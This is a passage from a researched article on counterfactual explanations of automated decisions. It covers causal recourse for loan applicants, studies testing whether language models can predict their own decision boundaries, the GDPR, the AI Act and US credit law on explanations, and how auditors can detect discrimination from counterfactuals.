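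The percentages depend on how quickly the benefit is assumed to fall as recourse becomes harder. If difficulty made no difference, any assignment that gave everyone a place would reach 100 percent. The remedy also needs a central planner who can assign applicants and move capacity between lenders, which competing banks don't have.

### Restricting advice to causes

König and colleagues recommend that providers advise only changes that make the applicant better qualified. The method they favour, improvement-focused causal recourse, looks for the action a with the lowest cost c(x, a) such that

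P(qualified after a | x, do(a)) ≥ t

where do(a) means that the person actually carries out the action, and t is a probability that the provider chooses. Getting unused credit cards would never satisfy this condition, however cheap they were, unless the applicant already met it without them. The cost function still decides between a raise and more years in the job, but it can no longer select gaming.

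The choice of t also affects the problem that Fokkema and colleagues describe. If the lender in their setting required a 90 percent chance of repayment, 50 of the 500 applicants who follow the explanation in the example would default instead of 250, and the share of wrong decisions would stay at 10 percent. Applicants would have to do more to meet this requirement, and some might be unable to meet it at all. Where places are limited, the stricter requirement would not create more of them.

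Restricting the advice also removes information. An applicant who is told only about her income won't learn that her lack of credit cards counted against her, and she might want to dispute that. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations without a causal model as useful mainly for auditing or debugging a system, not for advising people. A lender might therefore need to give the ordinary counterfactual as an explanation and a separate recommendation as advice.

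To make such recommendations, the lender has to know what causes repayment. It needs at least a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, but with the graph alone it can estimate only average effects for groups of similar people. Estimating effects for a particular person requires a full model of how each variable depends on its causes. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) attributes the shortage of research on causal recommendations to these additional assumptions. Avasarala and colleagues also assume that the causal graph is known.

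Experiments can't supply all the missing information. Plečko and colleagues constructed two causal models that fit the same records and predict the same result for every experiment, but disagree about whether a course would help a particular person.

Plečko and colleagues also point out that a second application is a new event, not a replay of the first with one thing changed. In their example, a student scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1, and going to office hours adds one point. If everything else stayed the same, she would score exactly 1 and pass. But only her ability carries over to the second attempt, while her sleep and stress vary. Given her first score, her chance of passing is 50 percent. Advice that only just gets an applicant to the boundary can therefore fail half the time, even when the estimated causal effect is exactly right and the pass mark hasn't moved.

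## Counterfactual explanations of language models

The distances described so far compare two rows of a table that have the same columns, but text has no columns. Suppose a lender uses a language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, to read applicants' letters and decide on their loans. Anyone looking for a counterfactual can replace, delete, add or reorder words, so there is no fixed list of features to change and no obvious unit for the size of a change.

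Researchers mostly use two kinds of distance for text. Edit distance counts the words or characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Semantic distance uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists.

The two can disagree. Suppose the applicant's letter contains the sentence "I lost my job in March", and either of these changes would get her the loan:

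- "I lost my keys in March."
- "I lost my job in March but found a better one in April."

The sentence about keys is nearer in edit distance, because it replaces one word while the other adds seven. The sentence about the better job would normally be nearer in semantic distance, because it is still about losing a job. It is also the only one of the two that gives her useful information.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, turn edit distance into a closeness score:

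closeness = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

One of their examples starts from the eleven-word sentence "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Changing it to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" takes seven word edits, which gives a closeness of 0.36. Changing it to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience" takes three, which gives a closeness of 0.73.

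Showing that no smaller edit would have worked is much harder. For a 20-word letter and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one word and about 475 billion ways to replace two. Exact solvers can prove optimality for tree-based models, but they have no practical counterpart for language models.

### Searching from outside and asking the model

An outside search edits the input, runs the model on the result and keeps the edits that change its answer. The candidate edits may come from a program that swaps keywords or from another language model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated investigator that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. It looks for informative edits rather than the smallest ones. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a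 short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest value the function could return. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

An outside edit can still change more than the researcher intended. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added descriptions of race and sex to medical exam questions, and the models' answers changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20 percent). These changes can't be attributed to race and sex alone. The added phrase usually also gave the patient's age as 45, so one case began with a 45-year-old white man and continued with a 25-year-old woman. The models also answered with some randomness.

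The other approach is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. This takes one extra question and produces a fluent reply, but it does not ensure that the reply is true. As noted earlier, valid counterfactuals are always true of the model, but we can rely on this only after checking that the counterfactual in the reply is valid.

### Testing a model's account of itself

In the check, the model makes a decision, then rewrites the input with the smallest change that would have reversed it, and then decides on the rewritten input in a fresh session. The fresh session prevents the model from seeing its earlier answer, which could influence the new one.

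*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) examined models of several families and sizes on a range of datasets. The models sometimes struggled to write a counterfactual, and when they did, their own predictions often did not match it.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) returned to tabular data in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* to find out whether a smaller change would have sufficed. They wrote each row as a sentence for the language models to read, and kept the tables small enough to cover every possible case. For income, they combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education, which gave 1,920 people. They mapped each model's entire decision boundary by asking it whether each person earned more than $50,000. They did the same for house prices (1,600 cases) and heart disease (1,936 cases).

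Because they knew the boundary, they could calculate the excess distance, which is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest valid one. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old but would predict a high one from the age of 34. Under Gower's distance, with two features and an age range of 79 years, the nearest valid counterfactual is at a distance of (4/79)/2 = 0.025. If the model proposes an age of 45, the distance is 0.095 and the excess is 0.07. If it proposes 32, the counterfactual is invalid.

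Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was far from the nearest. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but their excess distance averaged 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease, where 1 is the full span of the data. o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time when asked what would put a house above $1.5 million.

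When the prompt asked for the smallest change, most of the counterfactuals were invalid. Average validity on the income data fell from 97 to 36 percent. For o3 it fell to around 40 percent, although its valid counterfactuals now had an excess of only 0.01 to 0.02. Averaged over all models and datasets, the models found a nearest counterfactual 14.9 percent of the time, up from 2.9 percent without the instruction.

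The choice of distance made little difference to this pattern. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on house prices.

| Distance | Valid, any change | Excess | Valid, smallest change | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower | 100% | 0.139 | 15.2% | 0.031 |
| L1 over MAD | 100% | 0.140 | 12.7% | 0.017 |
| L2 over standard deviation | 100% | 0.103 | 11.9% | 0.0001 |
| Semantic | 100% | 0.585 | 11.9% | 0.128 |

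The excess covers only valid counterfactuals, so the small values in the last column are less impressive than they look. A tiny change is valid only when the case was already close to the boundary, which leaves little room to overshoot.

### Why the small changes fail

Mayne and colleagues call this a trade-off between validity and minimality, but the two goals don't conflict in principle, because the nearest valid counterfactual meets both. One would expect a trade-off if the model were guessing. Suppose a model's boundary is between €1,000 and €10,000 above an applicant's income, and the model has no information about where except that each whole thousand is equally likely. If it always proposes €10,000 more, its counterfactuals are always valid and overshoot by €4,500 on average. If it always proposes €2,000 more, they are valid 20 percent of the time and, when valid, overshoot by €500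 on average. Only a model that could locate its boundary would give a valid counterfactual every time without overshooting.

The researchers also considered whether unstable decisions, with no clear boundary, could explain the results. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 percent of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Another possible explanation was that the models could not calculate distances. When asked which of four houses was nearest to a given one, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek-R1 models were right at least 98 percent of the time, yet none of them reliably found the nearest counterfactual.

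The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B writes out before answering suggests that the missing step was predicting its own answer. In the 30 examples that the researchers read, it calculated distances correctly but never attempted this prediction, and it often wrote about the decision boundary as though it belonged to some other model. Instructions to predict its own answer for each candidate barely helped. Validity rose from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the excess also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033.

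A simple remedy for invalid counterfactuals, used in *Mind the Gap* (Randl and colleagues, 2025), is to have the model write many varied candidates and check each one. If 20 percent of candidates were valid and each try were independent, ten tries would produce at least one valid counterfactual 89 percent of the time. But the reliability then comes from the checking, as in an outside search, and a provider with several valid candidates can again choose the one that suits it.

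### Results from 2026

Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits that would change the models' own classifications, and the larger models succeeded much more often. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the smallest Llama's edits changed its classification 3 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the largest Llama and 94 percent for the largest Qwen. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

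The task explains part of the difference from the earlier results. Any competent writer can turn a negative review into a positive one without knowing where a particular model's classification changes, but the price at which a model starts to call a house expensive is specific to that model. The edits also weren't necessarily small. The largest Qwen's average closeness was 0.78, which would mean about 110 word edits in a 500-word review.

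A second prompt had the models first list the words their verdict was based on and then change only some of them. For the largest Qwen, this reduced the edits from 22 to 11 percent of the text, and validity fell from 94 to 83 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, however, the edits shrank from 30 to 14 percent and validity rose from 80 to 94 percent. Smaller edits are therefore not necessarily less valid, at least when the relevant words are easy to find.

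Medical questions proved much harder. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues gave six models 150 exam questions each and asked for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct. The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts (25.3 percent). MedGemma 27B, a medical model, succeeded in 63.3 percent of its attempts. A DeepSeek model that answered 81.6 percent of the original questions correctly succeeded in 10 percent. In 57 percent of the failures, the change was too weak to make the target answer correct, as when a model changed a patient with signs of bowel disease from male to female. In another 26 percent, the model changed too much.

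In one successful case, the question asked for a dose of the anti-clotting drug heparin for a patient weighing 50 kg. The dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and doubling the patient's weight raised it to the target answer of 3,000. But the study didn't establish that this was the smallest change that would work. At 80 kg the formula gives 2,400 units, which is closer to 3,000 than to 1,500, so the model might already have switched to the target answer at that weight.

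The 25 percent is not directly comparable with the figures of Mayne and colleagues. The models had to reach one particular answer out of several, the first other option on the list, however medically remote it was. Language models, not doctors, judged whether the changes were realistic, and both judges were among the six models tested. One of them, GPT-4o mini, made 837 of the 900 judgements, so it must have judged at least 87 of its own 150 attempts.

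So the failure persisted in 2026, at least in the models researchers tested. Those models were mostly small or older, and neither study mapped a decision boundary to find the nearest counterfactual, so the original test still needs to be repeated on the strongest current models.

The closest evidence on stronger models comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected ordinary explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models then predicted how the explained model would decide a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score was

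(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70 to 80 percent, for example, the score would be 0.1/0.3, or 33 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations carried information about their behaviour. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Given a choice between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were reversed.

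This test is easier in one respect, because the model only has to describe what matters to its decision, not how much change would reverse it. An applicant who is correctly told that income counts still doesn't know whether she needs €2,000 more or €12,000 more.

### What the test shows about self-knowledge

When a counterfactual fails in a fresh session, the model has wrongly predicted its own behaviour, but a single failure may be chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers to the same input, and argues against treating one run as definitive. If a model approves a certain letter in half of all runs, an edit that makes no difference will appear to reverse a refusal half the time. Running both the original and the edited version repeatedly, as Karvonen and colleagues did with 30 answers each, largely removes this problem.

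A correct prediction is harder to interpret, because the model may have based it on general knowledge, as with the film reviews, and not on any access to its own workings. One way to separate the two is to test whether a different model can explain the first one's behaviour equally well. In the study of 18 models, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, a small but consistent advantage.

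Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and each other to predict whether a given edit would change an answer. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but any special access that models have to their own decisions appears slight.

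A model that fails to predict its own behavior may still be able to learn to. Mayne and colleagues note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate session. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to do this, the models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompt that the training had not covered, and nearly matched a much stronger outside model that saw the same conversations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that training made explanations more accurate on almost all the tasks tested.

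Training can also change the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) therefore compares a trained model's explanations with its behaviour before and after training. It reports that the explanations can match the new behaviour, even though every training example described the old one.

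## What the law requires of an explanation

A lender that refuses an application can often give several true counterfactuals, and EU and US law leave it largely free to choose among them. EU data protection law, the EU's AI Act and US credit law do not specify a distance function, a reference population or a rule for breaking ties, and neither does guidance from regulators. The closest guidance is a 1985 US staff interpretation, which suggests two groups with which a lender could compare an applicant, but for a different kind of explanation.

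### Meaningful information about the logic involved

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing them credit. Article 22 lets them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

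Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it did not. The regulation mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force, and they found no explicit link between the information people receive and their right to contest a decision. They presented counterfactuals as something companies could offer beyond what the law required.

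The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a different conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had told her too little.

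A second court, in Vienna, had to enforce that ruling and asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

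The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that CK can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score CK received, the company has to explain that too.

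The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, in which the company says how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is just as tentative, saying this "could in particular be appropriate". A counterfactual fits the description well, but the Court did not say which variation the company should report. For the loan applicant who is 12 points short, the company could report either €12,000 more income or three more years in the job.

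The words "different result" are also open to interpretation. The Court's example of a result is a credit profile, and in CK's case one company produced the profile while another refused her the contract. A scoring company might therefore argue that it only has to say what would have raised her score, even if the other company would still have refused her.

The judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. A single counterfactual may not meet this requirement, because an applicant who is told only about her income doesn't learn that her time in the job also counted. The Vienna court has to decide what is enough in CK's case, and another national court could reject a counterfactual that leaves out too much.

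Article 15 may not require a lender to tell applicants which distance function it used. The article concerns how a company reached its decision, and the lender uses the distance only afterwards, to pick the explanation. A data protection authority has a stronger claim to this information, because the GDPR lets authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks.

Companies can't avoid this scrutiny by claiming trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

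The Court treated mistakes in the data as a separate matter. People can use Article 15 to obtain the data a company holds about them. An applicant whose lender has recorded the wrong income can therefore find the error even if her counterfactual doesn't mention income.

### The AI Act and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements". The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system to make the decision must provide the explanation.

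The AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions that people make with the help of a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry's trade body Leaseurope notes.

Article 86 gives no method for identifying the main elements. A lender could name the factors that lowered the applicant's score most, or the ones that would be easiest to change, and the two sets may differ.

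It is also unclear when people can first use this right. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the Act's current timetable, under which everything applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. Article 86 is not one of them, so it is formally in force. But the amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, published in its legal database EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

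The amendments also restate an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, a bank using a scoring model today does not have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation until such a change occurs. Even a bank that first buys a model in 2029 might be exempt, if the vendor was selling the same model before the deadline and has not changed its design. For systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

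One reason for the delay was that technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Future standards could specify how to choose an explanation, but Article 86 does not require them to.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. Barocas and colleagues explain that lenders usually give no more than four, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The reasons must be the actual ones, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. Neither the Act nor the regulation clearly defines what makes a reason principal.

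The staff interpretation of 1985 suggests two ways to identify the reasons for a denial. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons. In the loan example, each €1,000 of income is worth one point and each year in the job is worth four. The averages in the table are invented.

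| | Points for income | Points for time in job | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 8 | |
| Average of those who just passed | 44 | 16 | Time in job (8 points) |
| Average of all applicants | 52 | 16 | Income (12 points) |

A lender that uses only two factors could name both, but if it uses 50, the comparison group could determine which four the applicant hears about. Under the interpretation, the lender may choose either group.

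This method doesn't need the MAD or another scale, because income and time in the job are both already scored in points. But many machine-learning models don't assign separate points to each factor. A lender that uses such a model must first decide how to divide the score among the factors. Barocas and colleagues note that the regulations don't specify a method for making factors comparable.

A principal reason is the factor on which the applicant did worst, while a counterfactual is a change that would have been enough for approval. An applicant with an income of €20,000 and nine years in the job scores 56, four points short of approval. Her 36 points for time in the job are far above both averages, so her principal reason is income. But if the lender uses L1 distance scaled by MADs of 6 for income and 2 for years, her nearest counterfactual is one more year in the job. That advice may be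 useful, but it concerns her greatest strength and omits the low income that counted against her.

Principal reasons are also less precise. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short or by how much. But a principal reason can be something the applicant cannot change. Barocas and colleagues therefore see principal reasons as justifying a decision and counterfactuals as guiding future action. A US lender that sent only the nearest counterfactual could break the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

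*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must also give specific reasons for refusing someone credit. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the reasons listed there do not accurately describe why they refused an applicant. Neither circular addresses how to choose among several specific and accurate reasons.

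The bureau has since withdrawn the 2022 circular, on 12 May 2025, according to its own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's summary, mentions multiple withdrawn items on credit refusals based on AI or complex models, so the 2023 circular was probably among them. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give the actual reasons, whatever model they use. New guidance on the details seems unlikely soon, because the bureau now issues guidance "only where necessary" and where it would reduce the burden of compliance, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers*.

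### Whether the provider should have this discretion

Wachter and colleagues see counterfactuals as a way to reconcile the interests of applicants and companies. The applicant gets a reason she can understand and use, while the company keeps its model secret and reveals nothing about its other customers. They point out that data protection law before the GDPR generally did not require companies to disclose their formulas, weights or reference groups. They also want companies to give counterfactuals for approvals as well as refusals, and for decisions that are only partly automated.

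The choice of distance can depend on considerations such as the person's capabilities, how changeable the features are, and any legal duty to disclose. These would vary from case to case, and under current law the company usually weighs them.

Barocas and colleagues object that partial disclosure gives the company a new power over the applicant. Companies like counterfactuals because they can keep the rest of the model secret, but that secrecy also lets them choose what to disclose. Part of this power is the choice of scale, which can change the explanation without changing the decision.

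A company's omissions can also mislead someone who follows its advice. Suppose the company tells the loan applicant that she needs €12,000 more income, and she takes a new job that pays €52,000. Her time in the job falls to zero, so she now scores 52 and is still eight points short. The explanation was true, but it did not warn her that she would lose points for changing jobs.

Even a well-meaning lender would find it hard to choose the best explanation for her, because it would need to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox", because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices.

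Wachter and colleagues are right that an explanation can be useful without revealing the model, and the Court of Justice accepted a similar idea. But their argument doesn't answer the objection about the provider's discretion, and the studies of disagreement between methods show how much room a provider has to exploit that discretion. The Court's procedure for trade secrets partly addresses the objection, because an authority could examine the model, the distance and the rejected alternatives without the lender having to publish them. How much an authority could learn from them is a technical question.

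According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues also proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who made the change it described would get the loan even if the lender had since retrained or replaced its model. But this would give the lender a reason to name a more demanding change than necessary.

Barocas and colleagues want the law to require companies, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations. Applicants could then find out which distance a lender used, though the lender would still choose it. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one that obliges lawyers to act in their clients' best interests. Under such a duty, a lender could not point an applicant to income rather than time in the job merely because that answer suited its business. A court would still need a way to decide which answer was better for the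 applicant.

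## What an auditor can infer from counterfactual explanations

An authority investigating a lender may want to know whether its model treats people differently because of race or sex. Wachter and colleagues hold that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. The law school experiment illustrated these claims, but both need qualifying.

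### When a change of race is proof

The first claim has a short proof. Let (a, z) be a refused applicant's file, where a is her race and z is everything else. Suppose her nearest counterfactual is (b, z′), where b is a different race. Restoring her real race and keeping the other changes gives (a, z′). If each changed feature adds to the distance, (a, z′) is nearer to her file than (b, z′). The model must refuse (a, z′), since otherwise (a, z′) would be a nearer counterfactual. So the model approves (b, z′) and refuses (a, z′), and these two cases differ only in race.

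A counterfactual that changes a person's sex proves slightly less than Wachter and colleagues' wording suggests. Suppose a refused woman's nearest counterfactual is a man with €3,000 more income. A man with exactly her file would be nearer still, so the model must refuse him too. Changing only her sex would therefore not change the decision, but the model approves a man at an income where it would refuse her. Wachter and colleagues add that such dependence on sex does not establish illegal discrimination, because a lender may have a justification for it.

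Every changed feature adds to the L0, L1, L2 and Gower distances, but the L∞ distance is just the size of the largest change. If the applicant has to raise her income by 1.2 units and a change of race counts as 1 unit, the search can return a counterfactual that also changes her race without increasing the L∞ distance, even if the model ignores race.

Mahalanobis distance can favour changing a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses only income, and a woman needs €20,000 more to change its decision. Half the applicants are men, the standard deviation of income is €10,000, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with being male. The distance to her counterfactual is 2.5 if she remains a woman and 2.24 if she becomes a man, because high incomes are more typical of men in these data. The explanation would therefore mention sex, although the model never uses it.

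The proof also fails if the search is not exact. In the repayment example, the nearest counterfactual is 33 months, but a search starting at 36 ends at 48. Suppose the lender searches once with the applicant's real race and once with the other, from different starting points, and keeps the nearer result. The first search might stop at 48 months, a distance of 12, and the second at 33 months, a distance of 3 plus a penalty for changing race. If that penalty is below 9, the explanation changes her race, although the model uses only the repayment period.

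An auditor who can query the model can check whether the change of race in a counterfactual mattered by restoring the person's real race and submitting the result as a single query. If the model now refuses, race made the difference, regardless of which distance was used or how poor the search was.

### When race does not appear

Suppose the lender that requires 60 points gives men nine extra points. The applicant who earns €40,000 and has two years in her job still scores 48. Being a man would add as many points to her score as earning €9,000 more, but her explanation won't include it. If a change of sex counts as 1, becoming a man and earning €3,000 more is at an L1 distance of 1.3, while earning €12,000 more is at 1.2. With the MADs of 10 and 2 used earlier, this lender could give men any bonus below ten points, and no refused woman's nearest counterfactual would change her sex.

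A counterfactual proven to be the nearest still gives the auditor some information about the effect of sex. The model must refuse every case at a distance of less than 1.2 from the applicant, including a man with her exact file and a man with €1,000 more. But if the lender had counted a change of sex as 1.5, the auditor could not even rule out that the model would approve a man with her exact file. Because the lender chooses this number, it controls how much an auditor can learn when the counterfactual does not change sex.

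Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, where they call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the original decision had left open. A counterfactual that is valid but not necessarily the nearest shows the model's decision only for the counterfactual itself. If the model could be any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth, the recipient can conclude nothing about other cases, however many such counterfactuals they collect. A nearest counterfactual is informative even for these models, because it shows that every case closer to the original gets the same decision as the original.

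Merely valid counterfactuals become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple, such as a tree of limited depth. Günther and colleagues say that practical methods don't guarantee the nearest counterfactual, but exact solvers now guarantee it for many tree-based models. Günther and colleagues also use a strict standard, because they count only conclusions that are certain, not evidence that makes discrimination more likely.

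An auditor learns less from a nearest counterfactual when a feature is frozen, meaning that the search may not change it. If sex is frozen, the result guarantees only that the model rejects nearer cases of the applicant's own sex. A rejected woman would get the same explanation even if the model approved every man who applied.

Proxies are a separate problem, because the model may not receive the protected attribute. Suppose a model does not use race as an input but gives nine points for living in certain postcodes, where 80 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants live. White applicants then get 5.4 points more on average. No counterfactual can change race, and one that changes the postcode reveals the connection to race only to someone who knows who lives there. The auditor therefore needs data on the applicants as well as access to the model. Wachter and colleagues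 themselves thought that large-scale statistical analysis would probably uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

### Testing the model directly

Instead of relying on explanations, an auditor can change only the protected attribute in a file and see whether the decision changes. In an example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), a bank refuses a woman and tells her three changes that would have led to approval, but withholds that it would also have approved her if she were a man. Changing "female" to "male" in her file would reveal this with a single query.

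Direct testing can also miss an effect. With the nine-point bonus, changing the applicant's sex raises her score from 48 to 57, and the model still refuses her. An auditor who could see the scores would notice the bonus, but one who sees only decisions has to test applicants closer to the boundary to detect it.

The auditor can also create a case in which changing only the applicant's sex changes the decision. According to the applicant's explanation, the model would approve her at an income of €52,000. At €51,900, it refuses her with 59.9 points but approves an otherwise identical man with 68.9, so one pair of queries reveals the 9-point bonus for men. If the model favoured women, the auditor would find the difference by testing an income just above €52,000.

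When race isn't one of the model's inputs, direct tests can show that the postcode affects its output, but not that the postcode is a proxy for race. They also cover only the model. Huang and Grote point out that when a person makes the final decision, anyone contesting it also needs to know how that person used the model's recommendation.

### How many cases to check

If a share p of cases would reveal a problem, a random sample of n cases misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The formula applies both to direct tests and to checks of whether explanations follow the provider's stated rule. In one experiment by Hinns and colleagues, 8 of 100 explanations broke the rule, so p is 0.08.

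| Share of cases that reveal the problem | Chance that 10 cases miss it | Cases needed to cut that chance to 5% | Cases needed to cut it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 36 | 56 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a small share p, an auditor needs roughly 3/p cases to reduce the chance of missing the problem to 5 percent. The 8 percent is an estimate from 100 cases, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 3.5 percent. To allow for that, an auditor would need about 85 cases instead of 36.

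The sample has to be random, and the provider must not know in advance which cases the auditor will choose. If the auditor finds no violations in 36 cases, they can be fairly confident that less than 8 percent of all cases break the rule, but not that none do.

Direct testing can be slow when the effect is rare. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, trained decision trees on the Adult census data and tested random pairs of people who differed only in gender. With a tree nine levels deep, they needed 248 queries on average to find a pair that the model treated differently. When the provider also disclosed the path each case took through the tree, an auditor needed 11. On credit card data with a tree 15 levels deep, the figures were 905 and 54. The disclosed paths were not counterfactual explanations, but the results show that truthful information about a model can make an audit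 much shorter.

### Whether opposed interests make explanations useless

Bordt and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations fail when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is correct, but a complicated model has no single correct explanation to check it against. The provider can therefore choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model to serve its own interests.

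Their experiments on German credit data produced more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient-boosted model also worked for logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model allowed many counterfactuals that changed one feature, while a random forest with similarly low error allowed none.

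Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can't query the model can't tell whether the explanations have anything to do with it. They add that explanations become useless once the auditor can query the model, because the auditor can then test it directly. They conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the provider some discretion has to forbid black-box models and require simpler ones.

Later research supports parts of this argument. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove that checking whether explanations are consistent with a model's decisions can take a very large number of queries when there are many features. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds counterfactuals and two other common methods of limited value for contesting decisions. Popoola and Sheppard state that after-the-fact explanation methods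 cannot certify that a model applies the same criteria to every group.

*XAudit* gives the best counterexample. With a linear model and L2 distance, the nearest counterfactual changes every feature that has any weight in the model. An auditor therefore needs only one exact counterfactual to tell whether the model uses sex, because in this case an unchanged feature must be irrelevant.

This result assumes that every feature can take any value, which is not true of most protected attributes. With scaled L2 and the nine-point bonus, the nearest counterfactual gives the applicant about €4,900 more income and 0.8 more years in her job, and moves her 44 percent of the way from woman to man. If the search is restricted to those two values, the nearest counterfactual leaves her a woman, at a distance of 0.94 compared with 1.03 for changing her to a man, and so no longer gives evidence that the model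 uses sex.

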